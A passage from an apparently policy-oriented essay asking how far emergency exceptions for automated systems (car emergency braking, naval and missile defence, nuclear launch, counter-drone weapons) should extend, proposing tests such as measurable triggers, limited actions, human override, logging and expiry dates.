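But the United Nations text calls the original limit "a first step", so its drafters had already indicated that it would rise. They also kept the restrictions on which roads the cars may use and when the emergency clause applies. The system must anticipate critical situations and act to keep them from arising. The exception now covers faster cars, but it hasn't spread to a different kind of decision.

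Directive 3000.09 is better evidence for the worry that the exception will spread. Its exemption first covered the defence of crews and garrisons, and now also covers the defence of machines with nobody aboard. This fits what Volokh calls an equality slope, in which people find it hard to allow something in one case and refuse it in a similar one. If a ship with a crew may defend itself automatically, a commander may see no reason to leave the unmanned ship beside it exposed, even though the exemption was made to protect crews.

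Nuclear weapons are evidence that the exception doesn't inevitably spread from one kind of weapon to another. Navies have used automatic guns for more than four decades, and the nuclear powers haven't taken this as a reason to automate launches. There is also no sign that automatic brakes made military planners more willing to automate weapons. The Phalanx, an automatic naval gun, was at sea long before most cars could brake automatically for a pedestrian. The greater risk seems to be that the exception will spread within a field, where the equipment already exists and the next case looks much like the last.

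### Tests for a narrow exception

Allowing automatic emergency braking without allowing every other emergency exception requires limits that don't depend on goodwill. The first is a measurable trigger. Regulation 157 bases its trigger on how much braking a car needs, while the Pentagon's exemption does not define "time-critical" in seconds. A vague trigger lets the person who wants to use the exception decide whether it applies.

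The machine's actions must also be limited, preferably to those against whatever caused the emergency. This limit would allow an interceptor to destroy an incoming missile but rule out a retaliatory strike, which kills people elsewhere. It applies however little time there is, so an attacker can't remove it by firing faster missiles.

For the exception to apply, a false alarm must do little harm compared with the harm the machine prevents, or the machine must be right nearly every time. The Patriot crews needed a better way to identify aircraft before firing in crowded airspace, and the 1983 warning system was far too unreliable for an automatic launch.

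A person should be able to override the machine where possible. An override adds little in the last second before a crash, but a defence system may stay in automatic mode for hours, and its crew can switch it off when friendly aircraft approach. The machine should keep a log, and someone other than its owner should review what it did. Regulation 157 already requires cars to store data on the interactions between the system and the driver.

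The last limit is an expiry date, because whether a person has time to act depends on speeds, sensors and staffing, all of which change. When the exception expires, its supporters have to show again that it is necessary. Without an expiry date, the small steps Volokh describes would all widen the exception, and critics would have to find the votes to repeal it.

| Test | Emergency braking | Missile defence | Nuclear launch |
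|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Yes, the braking needed | Partly, because aircraft can resemble missiles | Unreliable in 1983 |
| Limited actions | Brake, sometimes swerve | Shoot at the incoming weapon | No, it kills people elsewhere |
| Low cost of false alarms | Usually | Only with no aircraft nearby | No |
| Override where possible | Yes | Yes, if the crew has time | None after launch |
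| Logging | Yes | Yes, but often secret | Possible |
| Later human review | Yes | Yes | Too late to help |
| Expiry date | Rare | Ten years for the US policy | Would not make it safe |

These tests shouldn't just be added up. A government could give automatic nuclear launch an exact trigger, a perfect log and a one-year expiry date, and it would still be indefensible because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Emergency braking, however, doesn't need an expiry date if regulators keep reviewing the crash data.

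Missile defence qualifies for the exception in some places but not others, so the permission should depend on where the weapon is. A ship alone on the open sea can leave its gun on automatic, but the same setting near an airport could kill an airliner's passengers.

Governments will soon have to decide where this exception ends for defenses against small drones, which are cheap enough to send in swarms too large for any crew to handle one drone at a time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down such drones. A false alarm over a desert base may waste some ammunition, but over a city it could also injure people on the ground or destroy a hospital's drone.
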